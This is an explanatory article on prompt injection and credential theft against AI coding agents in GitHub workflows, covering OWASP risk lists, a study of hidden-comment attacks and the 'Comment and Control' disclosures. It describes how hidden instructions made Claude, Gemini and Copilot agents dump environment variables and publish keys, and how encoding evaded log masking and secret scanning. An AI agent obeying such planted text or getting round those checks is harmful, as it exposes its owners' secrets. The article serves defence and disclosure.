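# Prompt injection and secret handling in AI coding agents that call external model providers

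## How a coding agent works and which secrets it can reach

A coding agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and read their results. This software, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. Programmers use coding agents to write code, fix failing tests and review other people's changes. The model usually runs on the servers of a model provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The provider charges for use and identifies each customer by an API key, a long string that works like a password.

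A secret is a credential, such as an API key, that gives access to whoever holds it. Coding agents can reach many secrets, and they also read text written by strangers. An attacker can put instructions in that text to try to make the model follow them (prompt injection) and send a secret somewhere the attacker can read it (exfiltration). A hostile service between the agent and the model provider can get the same result by altering the traffic.

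Many projects already use such agents in their automation. For *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) searched the code on GitHub in September 2026 and found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action.

### One pull request, from event to comment

GitHub stores software projects in repositories. To change a project's code, someone opens a pull request, a proposal that the maintainers can merge or reject. An outsider without write access makes the change in a fork, a personal copy of the repository, and proposes it from there. The GitHub Actions service can also run automated jobs, called CI (continuous integration) workflows, when events occur. Each workflow runs on a temporary machine called a runner. Suppose a project has a workflow that starts a review agent for each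 new pull request.

When the pull request opens, GitHub starts a runner and issues a repository token for that job. The trigger that the maintainers chose determines which other secrets the job receives. Under the ordinary trigger, `pull_request`, a job for a fork gets a read-only token and no secrets, so it can't label or comment on an outsider's pull request. GitHub added `pull_request_target` in 2020 to solve this problem (Houwing, 2026, *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*). Under that trigger, the job gets the project's own token, with write access, and can reach the project's secrets.

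A review agent needs the model provider's key, so the workflow's trigger determines whose pull requests it can review. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, in the version of November 2026, notes that on public repositories its example review workflow runs only on pull requests from branches of the same repository, because GitHub withholds secrets from forks. The action also checks that whoever triggered the run has write access, unless the maintainers list exceptions. A project that wants automatic reviews of strangers' pull requests has to loosen these defaults, which puts text written by strangers on the same machine as the project's secrets.

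GitHub has restricted `pull_request_target`, the riskier trigger. Since 8 December 2025, the trigger has taken the workflow file from the project's default branch, which keeps old and vulnerable versions on other branches from running, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). On 18 June, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of checkout, the step that copies a repository's code onto the runner. By default, the new version refuses to fetch a fork's code under `pull_request_target`, and GitHub planned to extend the refusal to older supported versions on 16 July. The check doesn't cover workflows that fetch the code by other means or start from a comment on an issue, and maintainers can switch it off. It also doesn't keep a pull request's title and description away from an agent.

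By default, checkout leaves the repository token on the runner's disk so that later git commands can authenticate. Version 4 writes the token into the repository's git configuration file, according to a GitHub proposal titled *Set persist-credentials*, while later versions use a separate file in the runner's temporary directory. The newer location lowers the risk that someone publishes the token along with the project folder, but it offers little protection against an agent that can search the disk.

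Next the harness assembles the context, which is all the text and images that the model receives for one response. The review agent's context contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the title and description of the pull request, and the changed code. It also contains any instruction files, which are repository files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that a harness loads as guidance from the project's owners. The Claude Code Action reads CLAUDE.md on every run. The runner has not yet sent anything to the provider, but the outsider's text and the maintainers' text are already in the same input.

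The harness then sends the context to the model provider over an encrypted connection, with the API key in a header. The key identifies the customer to the provider's servers and is normally not in the text that the model processes. The provider can read both the context and the header. If the agent uses a router, a service that forwards requests to model providers, the router can also read both because the agent's encrypted connection ends there.

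The model returns either a reply for the user or a tool call, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes for OpenAI's agent. A tool call is a structured request to run a command, read a file or contact a service, and it has no effect until the harness acts on it. The harness checks the request against its permission rules and, if they allow it, runs it on the runner. On a laptop, a person may have to confirm each call unless auto-approval is on. In a CI workflow, nobody is present to confirm calls, so the limits on the agent depend mostly on the list of permitted tools. When the Claude Code Action is given a plain-text prompt, it provides no shell or access to GitHub's interface until the maintainers grant them.

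The harness adds the result of the tool call to the context and sends a new request. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that the prompt grows with the conversation and that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. Even without an attacker, if a command prints a password, the password leaves the machine with the next request and every later one until the harness trims the history. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists other places where copies collect, including execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages.

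The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. In Anthropic's review workflow, the agent posts its findings on the pull request as comments on particular lines or as one summary. On a public repository, anyone can read them, including the person who opened the pull request.

### The secrets on the runner

It is easy to speak of "the agent's credentials" as one thing, but a thief gains something quite different from each of them.

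| Secret | What a thief can do with it | Where it sits | How long it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider key | Run models at the owner's expense | The repository's stored secrets; the environment of the harness | Until the owner deletes it at the provider |
| Repository token | Read the repository and, with write permission, change code, issues and pull requests | A file that checkout leaves on disk; the environment of steps that use it | Until the job ends, or six hours at most on GitHub's own runners |
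| Cloud credentials | Enter the project's cloud accounts | Stored secrets, environment variables and credential files of jobs that deploy software | Until the owner revokes them, or briefly if the job obtains them on demand |
| Publishing credentials | Release software under the project's name | Stored secrets of the release workflow | Usually until the owner revokes them |

The model provider key is stored as a repository secret, an entry in the repository's settings that GitHub passes to a job when the workflow file refers to it. The harness commonly receives it as an environment variable, a named value that the operating system attaches to a running process. Commands that the harness starts normally inherit its environment. Some harnesses, such as Google's Gemini CLI, remove the key from the environment they pass to commands. The harness itself still holds the key, though, and Linux can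 let a command inspect the environment of its parent process if both belong to the same user. Isbarov and colleagues recovered a Gemini key from the parent process in their 2026 tests. If a key is stolen, deleting the repository secret leaves it valid, so the owner also has to delete the key in the provider's console.

The repository token is narrower. GitHub creates a new one for each job, restricts it to the repository that contains the workflow, and lets it expire when the job finishes. On machines that a project runs itself, the limit is 24 hours. This short life offers some protection, though automated theft takes very little time. GitHub made the token read-only by default in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories. By default, the Claude Code Action authenticates through a separate GitHub app, which can read and write code, issues and pull requests.

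A review agent doesn't need cloud or publishing credentials, but they come within its reach because projects put several tasks in one workflow or let workflows share storage. In its March roadmap for Actions security, GitHub (2026) conceded that it could tie secrets only to a repository or an organisation, and that credentials flowed broadly into reusable workflows by default. It said teams needed finer controls, which it planned to add. A workflow can also endanger a secret that it never receives. Houwing cites 2024 work by the researcher Adnan Khan, who showed that a job with a read-only token and no secrets could plant files in the cache that GitHub keeps between jobs, and use them to attack the release workflow. Late that year, attackers used this method against Ultralytics, a widely used computer vision library. They got their code into the project's build, poisoned the cache, and had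 the project's own release workflow publish two malicious versions. They uploaded two more with a publishing token that nobody had revoked.

A theft campaign from November 2026 gives some idea of which secrets runners hold in practice. The attacker used stolen GitHub credentials, not prompt injection, to push a script into other people's workflows. According to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026), the security company Aikido counted test pull requests in 61,764 repositories, and the script ran in more than 1,800. The script collected workflow secrets, credential files for cloud services and SSH (a protocol for logging in to remote machines), shell histories, and tokens for AI tools including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The attacker reverted the change within a minute of pushing the script. The attacker also altered access rules in victims' cloud accounts, so replacing every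 stolen key did not shut the attacker out.

An agent that can run commands can reach all of this, because the parts of a GitHub job aren't isolated from each other by default. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes everything in a job as one trust domain, with tokens in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can see. A prompt-injected agent with a shell could read those files, SSH keys, process information and workflow logs, then upload what it found or post it in a public issue or comment.

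Two protections that people often rely on, log masking and egress allowlists, have gaps. GitHub masks secrets in workflow logs only when they match the stored text exactly. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) reported on a campaign that the security company Wiz described in October 2026. The attackers printed secrets in altered form and then downloaded the logs through GitHub's own interface, so the victims had no outside address to block. An egress allowlist, which names the only network destinations a machine may contact, would not have stopped that download because a GitHub workflow has to reach GitHub, but it would close many other routes. As of March 2026, GitHub's hosted runners did not restrict outbound connections, and GitHub aimed to release a firewall preview within six to nine months.

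Short-lived credentials help more because a stolen one soon expires. A workflow can prove its identity to a cloud service through OpenID Connect, a standard for exchanging signed identity tokens, and receive temporary access, so the repository stores no permanent cloud key. Anthropic supports the same exchange for its own models. However, anyone who controls the job while it runs can still use its identity. In the October campaign, Wiz found that workflows on attacker-created branches had assumed the victims' cloud roles.

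When a developer approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, the harness saves the whole command, including any password in it, to a settings file on the developer's machine. The security company Apiiro found 104,185 of these files on public GitHub in 2026, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*. The files exposed 2,539 secrets, including an administrator's cloud key and the password to a medical-records database.

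### Prompt injection and the missing boundary

In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model, for instance by sending a chatbot a message that overrides its owner's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material such as a web page, an issue or a code comment, which the agent will read while doing someone else's task. Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect form in 2023 against Bing Chat and code-completion services, as Isbarov and colleagues recount. The indirect form is the main concern for coding agents. The victim doesn't have to do anything unusual and may never see the planted text.

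The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command and part of that text runs as a command. Programs can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no such separate channel. As Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, everything ends up in one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. A harness can label a passage as the output of a tool, and providers can train models to give such passages less authority. But the label is only more tokens in the same sequence, and training produces only a tendency, which no code enforces.

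Models have changed a good deal since Willison wrote in June 2025, so training may have narrowed the gap. Isbarov and colleagues found in 2026 that leading models increasingly resist instructions in the text of a pull request. But they got several of those models to comply by moving the instructions into an instruction file, which the harness presents as guidance from the owners. The harness thus gave the models wrong information about who wrote the instructions, and better judgement about strangers' text would not have helped much. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This is probably too pessimistic as a forecast for a current model, but it seems right as a rule for deciding what to leave on a runner, because an attacker can rephrase and try again with almost no effort.

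Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users get a model to produce something its maker forbids. The people who run the agent bear the losses from prompt injection, but developers who confuse it with jailbreaking tend to dismiss it as an embarrassment for the provider.

### Borrowed authority

The review agent is an example of what the computer scientist Norm Hardy called a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. An outside contributor cannot read the project's provider key, but can write text that the agent reads, and the agent can run a command that reads the key. No password check fails, because the agent uses a valid GitHub token and runs as a process the operating system permits.

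The standard remedy is least privilege, the principle that each component should have only the access its task requires. Kenney and colleagues trace it to the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, and apply it to agents along with the pair's principle that a system should check every access. For the review agent, least privilege means permission to read the code and post a comment, but not to push changes or publish releases. Kenney and colleagues stress that this protection is limited, because an agent that holds no secrets can still carry out a harmful action that its permissions allow.

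Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for the risk of theft. An agent is at risk when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The review agent meets all three conditions because it has secrets on the runner, reads a stranger's pull request, and posts a public comment. Removing any one condition prevents this kind of theft. The last two are hard to remove because the agent's job is to read strangers' code and publish an opinion on it. Some designs therefore move secrets into a vault, a service that adds them to approved requests so that the agent never holds them.

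Agents can also leak private data other than credentials. In mid-2026, Levi reported in *GitLost* that his team at the security company Noma had made GitHub's own agent workflows leak the contents of private repositories. The attacker needed no account with the victim and only had to post an issue in a public repository of the same organisation. GitHub had designed those workflows to keep keys away from the agent, but that does not protect private code the agent has permission to read. The condition also does not cover harm other than theft. A review agent hijacked by prompt injection can approve a flawed change or use up the project's budget for model use without sending out any private data.

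### Where an attacker can stand

An outside contributor is the attacker with the least access. This attacker cannot push to the main branch or see any secret, and can only open pull requests or issues and write comments. The hostile text enters the model's context when the harness assembles it. The attacker can steal a secret only through the agent, so the model's resistance to injection, the list of tools and the trigger settings can each block the theft.

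A supplier of tool results controls a web page, document, or MCP server that the agent consults while it works. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. The supplier's text arrives later in the loop, as the result of a tool call the agent made, so rules about who may open a pull request don't stop it. Dehghantanha distinguishes suppliers who write malicious content from compromised services that the agent already trusts. This distinction is useful because a team can vet a service more easily than it can vet the web.

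The operator of a router or other intermediary between the agent and the provider can attack without prompt injection. The operator receives requests in readable form, including any secrets that have slipped into the context and often a key in the header. The operator can also change the response so that the harness receives a tool call the model never produced. Even a model that resisted every hostile instruction would not prevent these attacks. Dehghantanha's five classes of attacker do not include such an operator, and Isbarov and colleagues exclude the case by assuming that the provider's interface is secure.

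A software supplier provides code that runs beside the agent or as part of it, such as the harness, a package that the project installs, or a ready-made workflow step. Malicious code in any of these runs directly, with access to the same files and environment variables, so the attacker doesn't need to manipulate a model. An attacker who starts with less access can also work up to this position. Houwing writes that in March 2025 attackers compromised one workflow component, reviewdog/action-setup, and most likely used it to obtain the access token of the automated account behind another, tj-actions/changed-files.

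## The OWASP risk lists applied to a coding agent

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for its "Top 10" lists of security risks, which developers and auditors use as checklists. Two of these lists apply to coding agents. OWASP (2026) published the current Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications on 3 August 2026. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications dates from December 2025, and OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies as contributors.

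In the LLM list, the model is a component inside an application, while in the agentic list it is an actor that can call tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems, as the security company Invicti explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents the agentic list as a response to how quickly chatbots had turned into agents that plan and act.

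A team that runs a review agent needs both OWASP lists, because the agent is a component when it turns a pull request into a comment for GitHub to display and an actor when it decides to open a file or run a command.

### The risks that bear on secrets

Prompt injection comes first in the LLM list. In 2026 OWASP widened the entry to cover instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and instructions that an attacker stores in an agent's memory, where they can affect every later session. The agentic list begins with goal hijack, in which a successful injection makes the agent drop its task and pursue the attacker's. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives an example based on EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. When the victim later asks for a summary of the thread, the assistant sends earlier messages and attachments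 out of the organisation.

Hostile material can also arrive through the supply chain, a risk on both lists. The LLM list covers third-party models, training data and software packages. The agentic list adds components that an agent loads while it works, such as tools and MCP servers. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, an attacker makes a GitHub tool return text that suggests further actions, and the agent performs them with its own credentials.

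Several categories describe what an agent can do once someone has misled it. OWASP attributes excessive agency to too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. A review agent with a shell, a write token and no human check on its comments has all three faults. The agentic list covers the consequences separately, including tool misuse, in which an agent uses legitimate tools within its permissions to do harm. For example, an agent that may read files and post comments can publish a credential file, and the harness's permission checks would allow both calls.

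Identity and privilege abuse concerns credentials that spread further than their owner intended. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant whose powerful GitHub token leaks to a less privileged agent when one hands a task to the other. An attacker who can send requests to the second agent can then make a private repository public. Unexpected code execution covers agents that generate or run unsafe code. Sotiropoulos's example is Auto-GPT, an early autonomous agent, which visited an attacker's web page and followed an instruction there to run a script, letting the attacker break out of the agent's container. A review agent that runs a contributor's tests is exposed to a simpler version that requires no prompt injection, because running the tests executes the contributor's code.

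The agentic list's general remedy is "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as granting only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. It goes beyond least privilege because it limits the agent's decisions as well as its access. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objected in a ReversingLabs article that restricting agents also restricts their ability to find and fix their own security flaws. That may be a fair point about an agent that maintains a system, but it has little force for a review agent, which can find flaws in a pull request without a publishing credential.

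Sensitive information disclosure covers any exposure of confidential data through an unauthorised channel. It can happen without an attacker, such as when an agent quotes a configuration file in a public comment. Attackers have also used GitHub comments to make review agents publish the agents' own keys. Improper output handling means that other software uses the model's output without checking it. The 2026 entry includes terminals that execute control sequences in the output, and programs that automatically fetch any external image or link in it. If an attacker gets the agent to put a secret in the address of an image on the attacker's server, a program that loads the image sends the secret to that server.

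Hidden context exposure replaces the 2025 category of system prompt leakage. It covers everything in the context that the user does not normally see, including tool descriptions and retrieved policy documents. OWASP advises designers to assume that outsiders can discover all of it and to treat none of it as secret. In an open-source project, anyone can already read the workflow file and the instruction files in the repository.

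Unbounded consumption is less obviously related to secrets. OWASP now defines it as an attacker spending almost nothing to make the victim pay for a great deal of computation. The attacker can do this with crafted prompts or stolen credentials. The usual limits on an agent's steps and tool calls help against crafted prompts, but they don't restrict a thief who uses the provider key from another machine. The owner needs a spending cap on the provider's side to limit that use.

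The following table applies these categories to the review agent. Codes beginning with LLM are from the 2026 LLM list, and codes beginning with ASI are from the agentic list.

| Risk | Asset | Way in | Damage | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (LLM01), goal hijack (ASI01) | Any secret the agent can read | Instructions in a pull request's title, description or code | The agent hunts for secrets instead of reviewing | Keep secrets out of jobs that read strangers' text |
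| Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) | Provider key, repository token | A file or command output brings a secret into the context | The agent repeats it in a public comment or log | Check comments and logs for secrets before publishing them |
| Excessive agency (LLM03) | The project's code and releases | The workflow grants a shell or write access that reviewing doesn't require | A misled agent changes code or approves a bad change | Read-only token; a separate step that posts the comment |
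| Tool misuse (ASI02) | Credential files on the runner | A harmful sequence of permitted calls | The agent reads a credential file and posts its contents | Limit file access to the repository's own folder |
| Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | GitHub app token, cloud roles | A job or agent inherits a credential meant for another task | An outsider acts with the project's authority | Credentials that work for one job only |
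| Supply chain (LLM04, ASI04) | Every secret in the job | A compromised workflow step, package or MCP server | Malicious code copies secrets directly | Fixed, verified versions; isolation of third-party servers |
| Unexpected code execution (ASI05) | Environment variables and files | The agent runs a contributor's tests or build script | The contributor's code reads whatever the job can read | A separate job, without secrets, for strangers' code |
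| Unbounded consumption (LLM06) | The budget for model use | Huge pull requests, repeated triggers or a stolen key | A large bill, or no budget left for real reviews | Spending cap at the provider; limits on runs and steps |
| Hidden context exposure (LLM08) | Standing instructions and tool descriptions | A contributor gets the agent to repeat them, or reads the workflow file | Better-aimed attacks; theft if they contain a credential | No credentials in instructions |
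| Improper output handling (LLM10) | Secrets in the context | Another program fetches a link or runs a command from the agent's output | The secret leaves, or the attacker's command runs | Plain-text comments; no output passed to a shell |

A third OWASP list, on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), was still in beta in November 2026, but its first entry, token mismanagement and secret exposure, is the closest match to secret handling. OWASP describes credentials written into code, long-lived tokens, and secrets left in a model's memory or in protocol logs. Attackers can recover them through prompt injection, a compromised context or debugging records. Secrets can also leak without the agent misbehaving. In Microsoft's *MCP01*, a guide to this entry, a developer writes a database password into an MCP server's code and uploads the code to GitHub, where automated scanners find the password within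 hours.

The lists recommend controls but don't supply any. OWASP has started to address this with the Agent Control Standard, an open specification whose donation it announced in September 2026. *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes points at which an agent platform lets separate software apply a safety policy while the agent runs. A project could in principle write a single rule against reading files outside the repository and use it with several harnesses that support the standard.

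### How OWASP set the 2026 order

Earlier editions of the LLM list relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026 the project also used incident data. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that its leaders gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and built classifiers to sort them. Of these incidents, 6,639, or 86%, had enough detail to be sorted. The practitioners' vote counts for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The leaders wanted to keep one noisy year of data from overriding practitioners' judgement, while still letting a wide disagreement between the vote and the data move a risk up or down.

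| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 (as system prompt leakage) |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

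OWASP's document lists the risks in this order. Invicti reproduces the list with the entry numbers, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the same order.

The practitioner vote and the incident record matched fully on sensitive information disclosure and in direction on excessive agency. This agreement is useful to anyone deciding what to protect on a runner, because the two categories cover leaked secrets and agents with more access than their tasks require. The widest disagreement was over misinformation, which was near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record. Improper output handling fell to last place even though OWASP had widened its scope. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that the fall reflects greater urgency elsewhere on the list and doesn't mean output handling has become safe.

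Prompt injection would have dropped out of OWASP's top ten if the ranking had used incident data alone. OWASP kept it first and attributed the low incident count to a "defense effect": security teams work hard to prevent prompt injection, so few clean examples reach a public database, and the count understates the danger.

A low count can't establish this explanation, though it is plausible. The count could also be low because few attackers try or because victims don't notice. A database might also record the theft of a token as a disclosure without mentioning the injected text that led to it. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that successful defence keeps the count low. Counting all attempted attacks, including failed ones, would help to separate these possibilities.

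### Attempted attacks on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, made such a count in November 2026, looking for text on GitHub that an agent receives but a person reading the page cannot see. In issues and pull requests, this is nearly always an HTML comment, which stays in the source text but never appears on the page. Projects also use these comments for harmless purposes, such as instructions in the form a contributor fills in.

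Their main dataset contains every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95.1 million items. They added roughly 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, to include comments and to reach back to August 2025. The archive is far from complete, and in August 2026 it held only about 2% of the issues the researchers had collected themselves.

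The researchers first searched one month of posts for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they removed automated reviews and posts by repository owners, 123 matches remained, but 116 were false positives, many of them ordinary English or discussions of prompt injection. So they looked for hidden text instead. After they filtered out the routine markers of known bots, 4.9 million of 142.7 million items contained hidden text. They then used two language models, one after the other, to narrow these to 13,141 items that seemed to address an AI. In 7,890 of them, all the hidden text came from the project's own templates, which GitHub had copied into the post. The researchers checked the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281, or about 16 per million of the original items.

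Only 43 of the 2,281 were attacks, which the researchers defined as attempts to turn someone else's agent against that person's interests. Another 1,519 were messages from projects to their own agents, 374 steered what an agent wrote (often the language of its reviews), and 345 were defensive, such as requests that agents identify themselves. About one in 3.3 million items was an attack. The complete four-month collection contained 32 of the attacks, or about one in three million items, so the archive's gaps hardly affect the overall rate.

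Attackers sought secrets in 19 of the 43 posts, usually by asking the agent to print its environment variables or send its repository token to an outside address. In 16 posts they tried to use the agent for some other job, and in eight they tried to forge its verdict. Most of the posts were in issues, and only four were in pull requests. Only two specifically addressed a code review agent, while 19 addressed any agent that happened to read them.

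These numbers weaken OWASP's explanation, because if hidden attacks are this rare, there could be few incidents even without strong defences. But the study leaves out instructions in visible text, code, commit messages and instruction files, so the true number of attempts is higher by an unknown amount.

Some projects may be at high risk even though the average is low. Nineteen of the attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, including four on Google's Gemini CLI repository. In nine cases the attacker named the agent's own tools or output fields, evidently after reading the project's workflow definitions, where those names appear. Some attackers may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers favour for testing. Nakibly and Babo still counted those six because the services can receive real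 secrets.

To test whether the attacks could work, the researchers replayed all 43 against five models, using mock tools that recorded each requested action without executing it. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never followed an attacker's instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, followed them in eight cases, including four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets and four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict. When the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model requested any of the injected actions. Most of the models resisted attacks that people had actually posted, which agrees with part of OWASP's explanation.

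The replay was small, however. Each model gave one response to each attack, so an attack that needed several steps got only one. Eleven of the 43 attacks were copies of the same bait issue. Even if all 43 had been independent, a model with no failures could still have a true failure rate of up to about 7%. The researchers tested no Google model, despite the attacks on Google's repositories. Some of the resistance also consisted of failing to answer: Opus returned nothing in 22 of 43 runs, and in 6 when the hidden text was removed. An outsider might therefore be able to stop an agent from reviewing a change by hiding an obvious attack in it.

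There is less evidence of the hard work by security teams that OWASP describes. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. Only one attacked project had removed the offending item. Teams may defend themselves in ways that leave no public trace, such as removing hidden comments before an agent reads them. But on present evidence, the scarcity of attempts and the resistance of recent models explain the low count at least as well as security teams' efforts do.

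The study also gives reason for caution about OWASP's use of classifiers. Nakibly and Babo's second model labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but people who checked them confirmed only 32. OWASP's classifiers had an easier task, because they sorted reports of known incidents rather than searching for rare attacks among millions of posts. Still, the incident counts behind OWASP's ranking depend on labels assigned by classifiers.

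### Categories and attack paths

A risk category can leave out much of how an attack works, as one attack on Gemini CLI shows. In July 2026 someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report about API keys. A hidden comment in the report claimed that the agent that checks for duplicate issues was in a special maintenance mode, and told it to use its shell to copy the workflow's repository token, in altered form, into a variable with a harmless-looking name. The alteration would have defeated GitHub's log masking, so any later step that printed the variable would have published the token. None of the five models in the replay followed these instructions.

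On OWASP's lists, this attack is both a prompt injection and a goal hijack. It also depends on excessive agency, because an agent that looks for duplicates has a shell, and on tool misuse, because the agent would use the shell to copy a token. The last step combines improper output handling with sensitive information disclosure. These categories rank first, second, third and tenth on the LLM list, but a defender could stop the attack at any of them. Removing the shell would probably be the easiest fix. The ranking can't show this because it lists each category separately, without the steps an attack needs or their order.

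The ranks also don't measure the probability of theft, which would require knowing how many agents were exposed to an attack and what share gave up a secret. OWASP combined votes with counts of reported incidents, neither of which includes those figures. Nakibly and Babo know how many posts they searched, but not how many agents read the 43 attacks or obeyed them. A team that worked down the LLM list in order would reach output handling last, even though a public comment is the review agent's most direct way to leak a key.

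Many projects coordinate their agents through hidden comments, for example to claim a task or record an approval, but anyone who can post a comment can type the same text. Such messages grew fivefold as a share of new issues and pull requests between June and September 2026. The researchers found 47 markers, across 10 projects, that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. They did not test whether the software reading these markers verifies the author. If it doesn't, an outsider could forge an approval without manipulating a model, though no attack using this weakness is known yet.

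Nakibly and Babo recommend that projects check who wrote a marker before acting on it, and that they grant permission only through a label or status that only maintainers can set. They advise removing hidden text written by outsiders but keeping what the project's own members and bots write, because removing all hidden text would break the project's own messages to its agents. For agents that read issues, they recommend withholding repository secrets and cloud credentials from any job that an outsider can trigger.

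## GitHub comments that made review agents publish their keys

On 15 April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan showed how an outsider could steal credentials from three widely used agents without running a server. The attacker writes text in a pull request or issue. The agent reads the text, runs the commands it contains and publishes the output on GitHub, where the attacker collects it. Guan named the method "Comment and Control", after the "command and control" channels that attackers use to direct hijacked machines. He found the vulnerability in an Anthropic product, then tested other vendors' agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his post about the method.

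The table sets out the three cases. The severity score follows CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10.

| Agent | Entry point | Secrets exposed | Return channel | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | Anthropic API key, repository token | Comment on the pull request; workflow log | Rated it 9.4, blocked one command, added a warning to the documentation, paid $100 |
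| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Title and comments of an issue | Gemini API key | Public comment on the issue | Accepted the report, paid $1,337 |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Hidden HTML comment in an issue | Repository token and three other credentials | File in a new pull request | Closed the report, reopened it, paid $500 |

Anthropic's review action pasted the pull request's title into its prompt, set no limits on Claude's tools, and passed on every environment variable. Guan wrote a title that seemed to end the quoted material and start new instructions. Claude then ran a harmless command and reported the output as a security finding. According to Daily AI Bites, Anthropic then asked whether he could steal anything more sensitive. Guan had Claude list the running processes with their environment variables, and the action posted the keys as a review comment. The same output went into the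 workflow log, which maintainers seldom read.

The Gemini action placed an issue's title, body and comments in the prompt, with a section of "additional content" at the end. According to a press report, the researchers added a fake section of trusted content after that section. Gemini followed the fake section instead of its safety instructions and posted its own key.

Guan calls this the first public demonstration of one injection pattern across several vendors' agents, but Rein Daelman of Aikido had earlier described the same pattern, under the name "PromptPwnd", in workflows that used Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's AI Inference. Aikido found that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected. It also found the flaw in Google's Gemini CLI repository, which Google patched within four days. The attack on Copilot is probably Guan's more original result, because GitHub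 had built more defenses around that agent to stop this kind of theft.

### Copilot's three protections

Copilot's agent works on issues assigned to it and opens a pull request with its solution. An outsider can't start it directly, so Guan filed an issue that asked for routine debugging and hid the real instructions in an HTML comment. A maintainer who assigned the issue would see only the debugging request. Copilot listed the machine's processes and their environment variables, encoded the result, saved it under an innocuous file name, and opened a pull request with the file. The 158 KB file held four credentials from the process that ran Copilot's MCP server: the repository token, a token for Copilot's own service, a personal access token and a one-time code for the job.

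GitHub had added three protections at run time, on top of the model's training and its prompt.

Environment filtering removes sensitive variables from the shell in which the agent runs commands. But the harness's main process and the MCP server kept their full sets of variables on the same machine, and the shell could read both sets. GitHub's engineers had assumed that a command could read only its own environment.

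Secret scanning checks the agent's changes before they leave the machine. It relies on leaked secrets keeping a recognisable form, such as the fixed prefix of a GitHub token. Copilot had encoded the process list, so the scan found no prefixes and let the changes through.

The network firewall limits the agent to approved destinations, on the assumption that attackers cannot read data sent there. But Copilot has to reach GitHub to deliver its work, and anyone can read a pull request on a public repository.

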